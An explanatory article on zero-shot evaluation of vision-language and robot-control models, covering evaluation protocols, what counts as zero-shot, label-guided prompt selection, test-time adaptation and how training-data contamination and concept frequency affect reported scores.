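# Zero-shot evaluation of vision-language and robot models, and how it compares with prompted and fine-tuned evaluation

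## What is evaluated, and what makes up an evaluation protocol?

Zero-shot evaluation tests a machine-learning model on a task it was not specifically trained for. The model has already learned from a large, general body of data. An evaluator gives it items from the task, with no further training or solved examples, and counts how many it gets right. Papers differ in the exact conditions they call zero-shot. Researchers use the method on models that connect images with language and, more recently, on models that control robots. They usually report the result beside scores that the same model or competing models get with a carefully worded prompt, a few solved examples, or extra training.

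An older image classifier could recognise only the categories it had been trained on, and adding a category meant collecting and labelling more photographs. Users of a model that does well zero-shot can skip that work.

### Three kinds of model

A contrastive model takes an image and a piece of text and returns a number for how well they match. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. One network, the image encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another, the text encoder, does the same for a caption. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both networks so that the embeddings of true pairs became similar and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar.

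Suppose someone wants to sort phone photos of pets by breed. The evaluator writes down the names of the breeds, the text encoder embeds each name, and the model picks the name whose embedding is most similar to that of the photo. In symbols, the probability of class $k$ for image $x$ is

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(s\,\cos(f(x), g(t_k))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s\,\cos(f(x), g(t_j))\big)},$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, $t_k$ the text for class $k$, and $s$ a scale that the model learned in training. The model can only choose from the list, so a breed that the evaluator left off can never be its answer.

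A generative vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Chat assistants that accept photographs use such models, for example when a user photographs a restaurant bill and asks what each of four people owes. An image encoder, often trained much as CLIP was, converts the picture into a form that a language model can process alongside the words of the question. The language model then produces its reply one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. An evaluator can either read the finished reply or look at the scores the model assigns to possible first tokens.

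A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the usual design as a policy $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ holds the images, the instruction and the robot's measurement of its own position, and $A_t$ is a chunk of $H$ future actions. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the model then predicts another from a new observation. The number of actions carried out before each new observation is the execution horizon. A small error early in a robot test changes every image the model receives afterwards, whereas a wrong answer in a list of questions doesn't affect the next question.

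### Pretraining, benchmarks and splits

Pretraining is the long first stage of training on broad data, before anyone chooses a target task. CLIP was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. A VLA usually goes through two such stages, because its makers start from a finished vision-language model and train it further on robot recordings. Kadam and Parsa report 970,000 recorded episodes for the open model OpenVLA and about 10,000 hours of recordings for $\pi_0$, a model from the company Physical Intelligence.

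A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. In ImageNet, a model must choose the right one of 1,000 categories for each photograph. In POPE, a model answers yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, which helps catch models that report things that are not there. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, ran each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 episodes per score.

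Many benchmarks have a training split for fitting a model's weights, a validation split for choosing between options (such as how long to train or which prompt to use), and a test split for measuring final performance. Separating the validation and test splits helps keep those choices from inflating the final score. If a researcher tries twenty prompts on the same 500 questions and publishes the best result, part of that result is luck with those questions and will not carry over to others.

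A zero-shot evaluation doesn't use the training split, but someone still has to choose the prompt, so it needs a validation split for that choice and a test split for the reported result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments) for outside testers, recommends trying things out by hand on two to five items, tuning on 70 to 80% of the benchmark, and reporting on the remaining 20 to 30%. The percentages are a rule of thumb, but the guide is firmer about keeping the two sets separate, and calls tuning on the reported items "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

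Robot benchmarks often separate training from testing by environment rather than by item. In CALVIN, a benchmark of long chains of simulated tasks, developers can train a model in environments A, B and C and test it in D. They can also train in all four and test in D, which is much easier. Choi and colleagues treat scores from the two setups as not comparable, although papers report both under the name CALVIN.

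### From bare zero-shot to full fine-tuning

There are several intermediate steps between leaving a pretrained model unchanged and retraining it for the test. The table orders them by how much target-task data they typically use.

| Preparation | What the evaluator takes from the task | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare zero-shot | The class names or the question, nothing else | Nothing |
| Engineered prompt | The same, plus a person's knowledge of the task | The wording of the input |
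| Examples in the prompt | Usually a handful of solved items | The length and content of the input |
| Learned prompt | Labelled examples to train on | A few numerical vectors added to the input |
| Linear probe | From one labelled example per class up to the whole training split | A new classifier on top of the frozen model |
| Full fine-tuning | Usually the whole training split or, for a robot, tens of demonstrations per task or more | The model's own weights |

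CLIP's trouble with the word "boxer" illustrates the difference between the top two rows. Radford and colleagues note that the word means a dog in a set of pet photographs, but a text encoder given only the bare word could as easily associate it with an athlete. They therefore inserted each class name into a fixed text, called a prompt template, which read "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." This gives the model no labelled photographs, but such photographs may still have guided the choice of template if the evaluator tried several and kept the one that scored best.

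A model can use examples in the prompt only if its input has room for them. A generative model can take three photographs with their correct answers, followed by a fourth for it to answer. CLIP scores one image against one text, so it cannot take the other three. A learned prompt replaces hand-written words with vectors trained on labelled examples while the rest of the model stays frozen. Kadam and Parsa describe a related method in the robot model X-VLA, which has a separate set of learned vectors for each source of training data, marking which dataset and robot an example comes from. X-VLA learns these vectors during pretraining, however, not for a particular test.

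For CLIP, a linear probe and the zero-shot classifier both give every class $k$ a weight vector $w_k$, take its dot product with the image embedding $f(x)$, and choose the class with the largest result. The zero-shot classifier gets $w_k$ by passing the class name through the text encoder, while the probe learns it from labelled images. Because the features and the form of the classifier are the same, this is an unusually clean comparison between describing a task in words and teaching it by example.

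"Few-shot" can refer to very different amounts of data. A 16-shot probe uses 16 labelled images per class, which is 16,000 images on ImageNet, while a few-shot prompt for a chat model may contain four images in total. The table is therefore ordered by the typical amount of data used, but a one-shot probe on a ten-class task can easily use less data than a long prompt.

Published scores for different kinds of model tend to come from very different evaluation protocols. CLIP's headline results are zero-shot with an engineered prompt. For VLAs, Kadam and Parsa describe supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as the default, and Choi and colleagues could test most of the VLAs they studied only on benchmarks for which a fine-tuned version was public.

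### The score as a function of model and conditions

It helps to have a notation for all this. Write $S(m,c)$ for the expected score of model $m$ under conditions $c$, as Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues do for robot tests in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026):

$$S(m,c) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid m, c\,].$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the model succeeds on one item or episode and 0 if it fails, and the average is over the items and any randomness in the test. A paper reports an estimate of $S$ from $n$ trials. If the trials are independent, the standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{S(1-S)/n}$. It is 1.6 percentage points for a model at 85% on 500 questions. Choi and colleagues ran 24 episodes per task in the simulator SimplerEnv, which gives a standard error of about 10 points for a robot at 50%.

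The conditions $c$ are the protocol, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". For a question-answering test, $c$ contains:

- the items: benchmark version, split, and any subset
- the preparation of the image: resolution, cropping, division into tiles
- the prompt template, with the order of the answer options and any solved examples
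- the generation settings, such as temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each token) and whether a built-in reasoning mode is on
- the serving set-up: numerical precision, software, and the company that hosts the model
- the scoring rule: the program that looks for an answer in the model's text, the fallback rule for when it finds none, or a second model that acts as judge
- the number of runs per item and the way of averaging them.

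For a robot test, $c$ contains:

- the simulator or physical scene, the tasks, and the starting positions of arm and objects
- the instruction, in the exact words that reach the model
- the camera views, their cropping, and the source of the robot's reading of its own position
- the meaning of the output numbers, which can be target positions or changes from the current one
- the execution horizon and the number of actions per second
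- the time limit and the check for success
- the random seeds, the number of episodes, and the weight of each task in the average
- the rule by which someone chose this saved version of the model over others.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so produces a new $m$, whereas a new prompt changes $c$. Readers can miss this when a paper uses the same name for the pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

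Evaluations labeled "zero-shot" can differ considerably in $c$, as two papers from 2026 show. *Beyond Captions* (2026), on training models with biomedical images, prompted models directly for the option's letter on its multiple-choice questions. *Tanawpamana* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on Philippine heritage sites, switched off the models' reasoning modes and asked for one sentence of reasoning before the final choice. Both set the temperature to 0 and are zero-shot by any ordinary definition. If that one sentence of reasoning helps a model, its score under one protocol would be a poor guide to its score under the other.

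The choice of protocol wouldn't matter much if changing it moved every model's score by the same amount. The score $S(m,c)$ would then be the sum of a model term and a protocol term, $a(m) + b(c)$, and the gaps between models would stay the same for any $c$. In *RAMP*, Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the protocol by putting 500 POPE questions to three small models, with the weights and images held fixed. In one condition, they compared the scores each model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first token. In the other, the prompt listed "A. yes" and "B. no", and they compared the scores for the two letters.

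Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 billion parameters, went from 85.2% to 87.0%, a change within the noise. TinyLLaVA, with 1.1 billion, fell from 82.4% to 66.0%. SmolVLM, with 256 million, fell from 71.8% to 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The order of the three models stayed the same, but Qwen's lead over TinyLLaVA grew from 2.8 points to 21.0. These are very small models by current standards, and the largest one's score barely changed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger systems. Still, the results show that a change of protocol does not shift every model's score by the same amount.

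When two scores come from different protocols, the difference between them has two parts:

$$S(m_1,c_1) - S(m_2,c_2) = \big[S(m_1,c_1) - S(m_2,c_1)\big] + \big[S(m_2,c_1) - S(m_2,c_2)\big].$$

The first bracket compares the models, and the second is the effect of the protocol on $m_2$ alone. For example, Qwen scores 87.0 with letters, and TinyLLaVA scores 82.4 with "yes" and "no". The 4.6-point gap is the sum of 21.0 points between the models and −16.4 points from the change of answer format.

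Using the same $c$ for every model isn't automatically fair. A prompt that suits one model may work badly for another, and the resulting low score reveals little about what the second model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring all models identically, but lets prompts and generation settings differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Testing this way estimates the highest $S(m,c)$ over the prompts and settings the tester has tried. That is a reasonable goal, but the result is a different quantity from $S$ at one shared $c$.

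Papers often print a single number per model and benchmark, as if $S$ depended on $m$ alone, and take some of those numbers from other sources, partly because rerunning models is expensive. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) combines scores from earlier papers with fresh runs for this reason, and states that it does not treat scores from different sources as controlled comparisons. For text-only models, *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) sampled 40 technical reports on openly released language models and found that 8 reran the models they compared against under one set-up. Two language models coded the reports, with a script to check that their quotations existed, and they agreed well on this item.

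In robotics, the missing information is often more basic. Choi and colleagues found that papers leave out random seeds, episode counts and details of how images reach the model. When they tried to reproduce published results, a single undocumented setting changed a model's success rate by as much as 55 points.

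## What counts as a zero-shot evaluation?

Researchers use "zero-shot" in at least two senses, and a test can be zero-shot in one sense but not the other. In the older sense, the model has to recognise categories that were missing from its training data. Since CLIP, the word more often means that the developers did not train the model on the dataset the test comes from. Authors also add or drop requirements, often without mentioning it.

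### Categories missing from the training data

In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) proposed giving a system a description of a task instead of examples, and tried this on character recognition and a drug-discovery ranking problem. The name "zero-shot learning" for this idea appeared a year later, as a play on "one-shot learning", which means learning a category from a single example.

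Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) studied the problem for photographs in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*. They pointed out that the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object, and that people have collected labelled images for very few of them. Their dataset, Animals with Attributes, has over 30,000 images of 50 animals and a table that gives 85 attributes, such as colour and shape, for each animal. In the standard split, researchers train a model on 40 animals and test it on the other ten.

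One early method trains a classifier for each attribute on the 40 animals. Given a new photograph $x$, it estimates how likely each attribute is and picks the test animal whose row in the table fits best:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \prod_{m=1}^{85} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)},$$

where $a_m^c$ is the table's entry for attribute $m$ of animal $c$, and the denominator corrects for attributes that are common anyway. With the right row in the table, the system can recognise a giant panda without one labelled panda photograph.

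The system only has to choose among the ten new animals, which makes the test much easier than real use, where familiar animals such as horses appear alongside new ones such as pandas. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) allowed all 50 animals as answers, a setting called generalised zero-shot learning. Its best method was 73.4% accurate on the unseen animals when only those ten were possible answers. With all 50 allowed, the same model was 0.4% accurate on the same photographs, while its accuracy on the 40 familiar animals stayed at 81.0%. The classifiers for the familiar animals produced higher scores because training had never included the unseen animals as counterexamples.

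Chao and colleagues proposed a simple correction that subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the score of every familiar class. A larger $\gamma$ raises accuracy on unseen classes and lowers it on familiar ones. Choosing $\gamma$ well requires labelled data, however.

By 2017, researchers usually took their image features from a network pretrained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, found that those categories included six of the ten test animals, among them the giant panda. They drew up a new split whose test animals were not in the pretraining categories. On the new split, the score of a method called ALE fell from 78.6% to 59.9%, and another method, SAE, dropped from first of 13 to ninth. Some of the drop may come from harder animals in the new split. But on a bird dataset where only one of 50 test classes had overlapped, ALE scored about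 the same on the old split (53.2%) as on the new one (54.9%). They also held that tuning a method's settings on the test classes "violates the zero-shot assumption", and set aside separate classes for tuning.

### Datasets missing from the training data

Radford and colleagues wrote that zero-shot learning in computer vision usually concerned unseen categories, but that they would use the term "in a broader sense", for generalisation to unseen datasets.

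CLIP's score on ImageNet would not count as zero-shot in the older sense. Radford and colleagues gathered its training pairs by searching for text that matched a list of 500,000 queries, which included every entry in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its categories. CLIP had therefore almost certainly trained on captioned pictures of most ImageNet categories.

They made the change because an unseen dataset can stand in for an unseen task, and Larochelle and colleagues had wanted models to perform unseen tasks. They were encouraged by a language model that was trained to write Wikipedia articles and also learned to transliterate names between languages, without being set that task. They accepted that the substitution works better for some datasets than for others. A collection of house numbers from Google Street View tests a recognisable task, reading street numbers.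 But they could not name the real task behind CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs built as a general benchmark for classifiers. On a dataset like that, they wrote, a zero-shot score is more a measure of how well the model handles a new kind of picture.

For text models, *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) describes models that do tasks "without having explicitly accessed any supervised samples". The word "explicitly" matters because a large scrape of the web can contain solved examples that nobody put there deliberately. *A Good Prompt Is Worth Millions of Parameters* (2021), on vision-language models, is stricter about preparation and allows the model no access to the training set or the development (validation) set.

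*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of zero-shot evaluation for systems that check claims against written evidence by building a small logical proof. In "zero-shot generalization", the model has had no training on such proofs. In "zero-shot transfer", it has trained on one dataset of proofs and is tested on a different one. One system in the paper's comparison had trained on 145,000 claims, so its scores on new kinds of claim count as transfer. The distinction is useful because a table would otherwise list both kinds of result under the same heading, even though only one of the systems had trained on proofs.

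### Five conditions

These definitions draw on five conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold:

- No training on the target: nobody has updated the model's weights on data from the task under test.
- No solved examples in the prompt.
- No choices made with the target's labels: whoever picked the prompt, the class names, the thresholds or the saved version of the model did so without looking at scores on labelled data from the task.
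- No test material in pretraining: for Xian and colleagues this covers whole categories, and for Radford and colleagues it covers the test images themselves.
- No adjustment at test time: the system does not adapt itself to the test images, even without labels.

Few evaluations meet all five conditions, so it helps to consider what a zero-shot score is for. Lampert and colleagues had in mind a person with a new task and no labelled data for it. The score is useful to that person if they could follow the same procedure on their task. If the procedure needs labels they don't have, the score probably overstates the performance they would get.

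### Choices made with labels

CLIP meets the first two conditions but not the one about labels. In their section on limitations, Radford and colleagues wrote that they had "repeatedly queried performance on full validation sets" to guide CLIP's development. They noted that these sets often hold thousands of labelled examples, and called this unrealistic for true zero-shot use. They also described their main collection of 27 datasets as adapted to CLIP during the work.

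Radford and colleagues did not estimate how much this raised the scores. The effect of architecture and training choices is probably small, because all 27 datasets share them, which leaves little room to fit any single one. Separate prompts for each dataset make that easier. Besides the pet template, they wrote "a satellite photo of" for satellite images and put quotation marks around text that the model had to read.

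Anyone who knows that the images come from a satellite can write such a template without seeing a label, and the same is true of class names. Two of the datasets, one of flowers and one of German traffic signs, seemed to come with numbered categories instead of names, so Radford and colleagues had to supply the names. Writing templates and class names breaks no condition if the evaluator writes them once and keeps them, rather than picking the best of several versions by labelled accuracy. The team reports that particular wordings "worked well" or improved performance, which suggests that they compared scores for different wordings.

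Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much this kind of selection helps text models. They gave nine models factual questions of 41 types, such as a person's birthplace, with five solved examples in the prompt and up to 16 candidate wordings for each type. They chose a wording in two ways. The first, used in earlier papers, relied on accuracy on further labelled questions. The second used only the five examples, hiding each in turn and checking how well the model predicted it from the other four.

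Wordings chosen with the extra labels were 5 to 7 points more accurate. Choosing with the five examples alone closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. Perez and colleagues call the first approach "tuned" few-shot learning and the second "true" few-shot learning, and argue that a tuned result should be compared with ordinary training on the same total amount of data. The language models they tested date from 2019 and 2020, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. But a zero-shot evaluator has a harder problem, with no labeled examples for choosing a wording, and can expect only the accuracy of an average prompt.

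*Jolia* (2026) tested models that detect abnormalities in CT scans, using eight prompt templates. For some models, the best and worst templates differed by as much as 24 points in AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random abnormal scan above a random normal one. *Jolia* treats picking the best template on validation data as unfair and instead averages the similarity scores over all the templates, which a hospital could also do without labelled scans.

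Other papers use labels less directly. *CARPRT* (2026), a method for weighting 247 templates, has no validation data for choosing one of its settings, so it uses a single value that works well across all its test datasets. That choice relies on labelled accuracy on those same datasets, but one shared number can carry very little information about any of them. *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (2026) searches a generative model for the attention heads (small components that each pass on part of the information) that classify best. In its "text-zero-shot" setting, it ranks the heads by labelled accuracy on 100 tasks sampled from ImageNet. For flowers or aircraft, this ranking uses no labels from the target, and someone with a new task could reuse it. It can fairly be called "zero-shot transfer" in the sense used by Strong and colleagues.

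Strong and colleagues took more care than most. They wrote their prompts using a separate dataset and set the confidence threshold at 0.5 because there were two possible answers. But their system also weights its question templates by the model's confidence, which it collects in one pass over the entire dataset. This requires no labels, but it does require all the questions in advance, which a person checking a single claim would not have.

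### Adjusting the model during the test

Test-time adaptation methods adjust to unlabelled test data. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. Episodic methods use only the image they are about to classify, while online methods also use what they have learned from earlier test images.

Test-time prompt tuning, a well-known episodic method, makes 64 altered copies of each test image, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts the prompt's numerical vectors slightly so that the predictions for these copies agree more firmly. It then classifies the image and resets the vectors. Imam, Gani and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization*, update attention weights in the encoder instead, and still describe their results as obtained in "strict zero-shot settings".

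ZERO, by Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024), in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, changes no weights and no prompt vectors:

1. It makes a set of randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, typically 64.
2. CLIP computes class probabilities for each copy.
3. The method keeps the most confident 10%, which is six copies.
4. It sets the softmax temperature to zero, which turns each copy's probabilities into a single vote for its top class.
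5. The class with the most votes is the answer.

Farina and colleagues report that ZERO raised the ImageNet accuracy of one version of CLIP from 66.7% to 69.3%. Sheng and colleagues reran ZERO and other methods under equal conditions on a smaller CLIP model. ZERO raised average accuracy over ImageNet and four of its variants from 44.2% to 47.5%, but on ten more specialised datasets it got 55.8%, the same as plain CLIP.

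ZERO can reasonably be called zero-shot. Its answer for a photograph depends on that photograph alone, and a user with one unlabelled picture can run the whole procedure. In the notation of the previous section, it changes the conditions $c$ and leaves the model $m$ unchanged. Methods that update prompt vectors or weights and then reset them are harder to classify because, strictly speaking, they do train on the target's data, although without labels and one image at a time. Most readers would understand "zero-shot with test-time adaptation", but "zero-shot" alone would mislead them in a column next to plain CLIP.

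Online methods should have their own name, because their scores depend on which other images are in the test. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, plain CLIP scored 23.7% in tests by Sheng and colleagues, while one online method scored 37.8%. Older work on unseen classes already reported such results separately, using the term "transductive" for methods that may use unlabelled images of the test classes. In reruns by Xian and colleagues, one method scored 80.4% on Animals with Attributes without such images and 94.9% with them.

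Benchmarks suit test-time adaptation methods because they usually have plenty of images from every class. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs et al., 2025) varied the number of classes present and the order in which images arrived. On these more realistic streams, existing methods consistently made the model less robust than it was before adaptation. An online score therefore depends on the image stream as well as the model, and a user whose images arrive differently may do better with plain CLIP.

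### Training splits, rescaled depth and sample answers

Developers of generative models usually finish with instruction tuning, which is training on requests paired with good answers. Suppose the training data includes the training split of a visual question-answering benchmark, and an evaluator then runs the benchmark's test split. The test looks zero-shot to the evaluator because the weights are fixed and the prompt contains no examples. But the model has already been trained on thousands of questions by the same annotators, with answers in the same style. The developer has fine-tuned it on the target benchmark, so the result can't defensibly be called zero-shot in any of the senses above. The same model may still qualify as zero-shot on a different benchmark, so the label has to describe a model and a benchmark together.

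Depth estimation raises a different problem. A model receives one photograph and estimates how far away each point in it is. A single photograph doesn't settle the absolute scale, because a doll's house and a real house can produce the same picture. Many models therefore predict depth only up to an unknown scale and shift. To score them, evaluators commonly fit two numbers for each image, using the true depths $d_i^*$:

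$$(\hat{s}, \hat{t}) = \arg\min_{s,t} \sum_i (s\,d_i + t - d_i^*)^2,$$

and then measure the error of $\hat{s}\,d_i + \hat{t}$.

Suppose three points are 2, 4 and 6 metres away. Model A outputs 1, 2 and 3, and model B outputs 2, 4 and 7. In metres, B is much closer. After each output is rescaled to fit the true distances, A is perfect and B is not, so their ranking flips. This fit uses the true distances for the test image, which a user without a measuring device wouldn't have. But it sets only two numbers, which can't supply the shape of a scene with hundreds of thousands of points. The rescaled score can fairly be called "zero-shot relative depth", but not "zero-shot depth in metres", and a table shouldn't compare it with the score of a model whose raw output was scored directly.

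The last case is a prompt that includes sample answers. The question "What is in this picture?" has good answers at several levels of detail, from "a dog" to "a husky asleep on a porch", so an evaluator who wants breeds may add a few samples, such as "beagle" and "Siamese cat". These are not solved examples, because no image comes with them. They also reveal less than the complete list of possible answers that CLIP normally receives, so if that list is acceptable for CLIP, a few samples are acceptable for a chat model.

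An evaluator can write the candidate answers or take them from the published class names without using any labelled examples. Copying the most frequent answers from the labelled data, however, inflates the score of a model that falls back on those answers when unsure.

The table compares these cases with the five conditions. "Depends" in the pretraining column means the answer varies with the underlying model and its training data. Radford and colleagues found some copies of test images in CLIP's training data.

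| Case | No training on target | No solved examples in prompt | No choices from target labels | No test material in pretraining | No test-time adjustment | Fair description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP as published | Met | Met | Not met | Some copies | Met | Zero-shot transfer, with labelled data guiding development |
| Prompt written from knowledge of the task | Met | Met | Met | Depends | Met | Zero-shot |
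| Prompt chosen by labelled score on the target | Met | Met | Not met | Depends | Met | Zero-shot with a tuned prompt |
| ZERO | Met | Met | Met if its settings come from elsewhere | Depends | Only the way of combining predictions changes | Zero-shot with voting over image copies |
| Episodic tuning of prompt or weights | Unlabelled, reset after each image | Met | Met if its settings come from elsewhere | Depends | Not met | Zero-shot with test-time adaptation |
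| Online adaptation | No labels, but learns from earlier test images | Met | Met if its settings come from elsewhere | Depends | Not met | Online or transductive adaptation |
| Instruction tuning on the benchmark's training split | Not met | Met | Depends | Depends | Met | Fine-tuned |
| Depth rescaled to the true values | Met | Met | Not met | Depends | Not met | Zero-shot relative depth |
| Sample predictions in the prompt | Met | Met, as no images come with them | Met if invented or taken from class names | Depends | Met | Zero-shot, with the prompt published |

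## Does a zero-shot score show generalisation if the test material was in the training data?

Developers collect most pretraining data from the web, where many benchmarks are also public, so a model may have already trained on material related to a test. That material may be the test images or questions themselves, other images of the same things (such as thousands of photos of beagles before a test of dog breeds), or questions in the benchmark's style, from which the model can learn which answers tend to be right. Each kind of exposure can raise the score, but they differ in how well the resulting score predicts performance on new photographs and new questions.

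### Copies of the test items

CLIP's developers searched their own training data for copies of test images. They ran a duplicate detector on 35 evaluation datasets, inspected the closest matches by hand, and set a similarity threshold for each dataset. They then compared zero-shot accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the "clean" images, which had no match in training. If a share $q$ of the test images has a match, the inflation is

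$$A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}} = q\,(A_{\text{overlap}} - A_{\text{clean}}).$$

The median $q$ was 2.2%, and nine datasets had no detected overlap. Even if copied images scored 20 points higher than the rest, a typical score would rise by only about 0.4 points. The largest rise the developers found was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. The most overlap, 21.5%, was in a test of guessing which country a photo was taken in, where accuracy rose by 0.2 points, so the copied photos scored only about one point higher than the others. The developers attribute this to captions that often did not mention the location, so training on the picture did not teach the model the answer.

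The CLIP paper acknowledges that it was not possible to check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. Copied images can also differ from the rest in difficulty. In one video dataset, many of the "copies" were black transition frames, and accuracy on the copies was about 20 points lower. Still, the analysis is decent evidence that copied images did little to raise CLIP's scores.

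That reassurance doesn't extend to generative models, because a test item copied into their instruction-tuning data comes with its answer. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) traced patient and slide codes from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour samples, through the training sets and benchmarks for models that read pathology slides. Between 92.3% and 100% of the test cases also appeared in the instruction-tuning data, and accuracy differed consistently between leaked and clean slides. The audit concludes that claims of zero-shot generalisation in this field are unreliable, because the benchmarks can't distinguish reasoning from recall of a particular patient or hospital.

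CLIP's developers chose not to delete copies of test material before training, because that would require knowing every future test in advance. Deletion is feasible when the list of tests is fixed. In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, the DatologyAI Team (2026) removed material that overlapped with any part of its evaluation suite before training.

Outsiders usually can't search the training data, and *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) found that the detection methods used for text models work badly on vision-language models. One method measures perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, as it often does after training on it. LLaVA-1.5 had a perplexity of 1.45 on the training questions of one benchmark and 1.44 on the validation questions of another, so perplexity did not distinguish the two sets. Another method hides part of a question and asks the model to fill it in,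 but the image often contains the hidden words. Benchmarks can instead keep replacing their questions, as *MMBench-Live* (2026) does.

### Familiar concepts in new images

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how often the things in a test had appeared in pretraining. They drew up a list of 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, using class names for classification and nouns from the captions or prompts for other tasks. They then counted each concept in five pretraining datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs:

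1. They searched the captions for those containing every word of the concept's name, after reducing words to their dictionary form.
2. They ran an image-tagging model, RAM++, which marked the concepts visible in each picture.
3. They counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the picture matched.

They compared these counts with the results of 10 CLIP-style models and 24 models that generate images from text. For the CLIP-style models, zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count $n$:

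$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n.$$

If a model is 30% accurate on concepts with 100 training pairs and $b$ is 10 points, its accuracy is 40% at 1,000 pairs, 50% at 10,000 and 60% at 100,000. Equal gains in accuracy therefore need exponentially more data. A slope of ten points is realistic, since the model in the middle row of the table below gained about 31 points over three tenfold increases in count.

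Near-copies could explain the pattern, because common concepts are more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images. Udandarao and colleagues checked this with a model trained on a set of 200 million pairs from which the 50 million most similar to test images had been removed. Its accuracy was much lower, but the log-linear relation remained. Another possible explanation is that rare concepts are harder, since many are bird species or aircraft variants that most people couldn't tell apart. The relation also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a very different mix of concepts, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

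The concepts with a count of zero come closest in this study to the older sense of zero-shot learning, where the test categories are unseen in training. Udandarao and colleagues left them out of their main plots because the counts are noisy, but reported them separately. The table gives average percentage accuracy for three of their ten models.

| Pretraining data and model | Count 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
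|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs (CC-3M), ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| 12 million pairs (CC-12M), ViT-B-16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| 400 million pairs (LAION-400M), ViT-L-14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that accuracy is significantly lower on zero-count concepts than on the others, which is true of the two smaller datasets. In the last row, however, zero-count concepts score 60.4%, which is far from failure and slightly higher than the score for concepts counted one to ten times.

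Miscounting probably explains much of this. The researchers set the image tagger to avoid false matches even if it missed real ones, so a concept with a count of zero may well appear somewhere in the 400 million pairs. But the model may also combine things it has learned. For example, the red-necked grebe, a water bird, had a count of zero, but a model that has learned what grebes and red necks look like might identify it from its name. The study looked at concepts only in isolation, so we can't tell how much of the 60.4% comes from such combinations.

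Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!", with 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L-14 scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on this test. The best of the 40 models they tried, which was larger and trained on more carefully filtered data, scored 83.4% and 71.9% respectively. Developers can evidently narrow the gap, although even this model did worse on rare concepts.

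### Answering without the image

A generative model can sometimes answer a question about a picture from the text alone. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives two examples from published benchmarks. "What is the capital of Nebraska?" needs only general knowledge, and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" contains its own answer.

Other clues are less obvious, and a model can learn them by training on questions of the same style. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Mirage* with a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They fine-tuned a small text-only model, released a year before the benchmark, on the public training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The model had never processed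 an X-ray, so it must have relied on patterns in the wording and the answer options.

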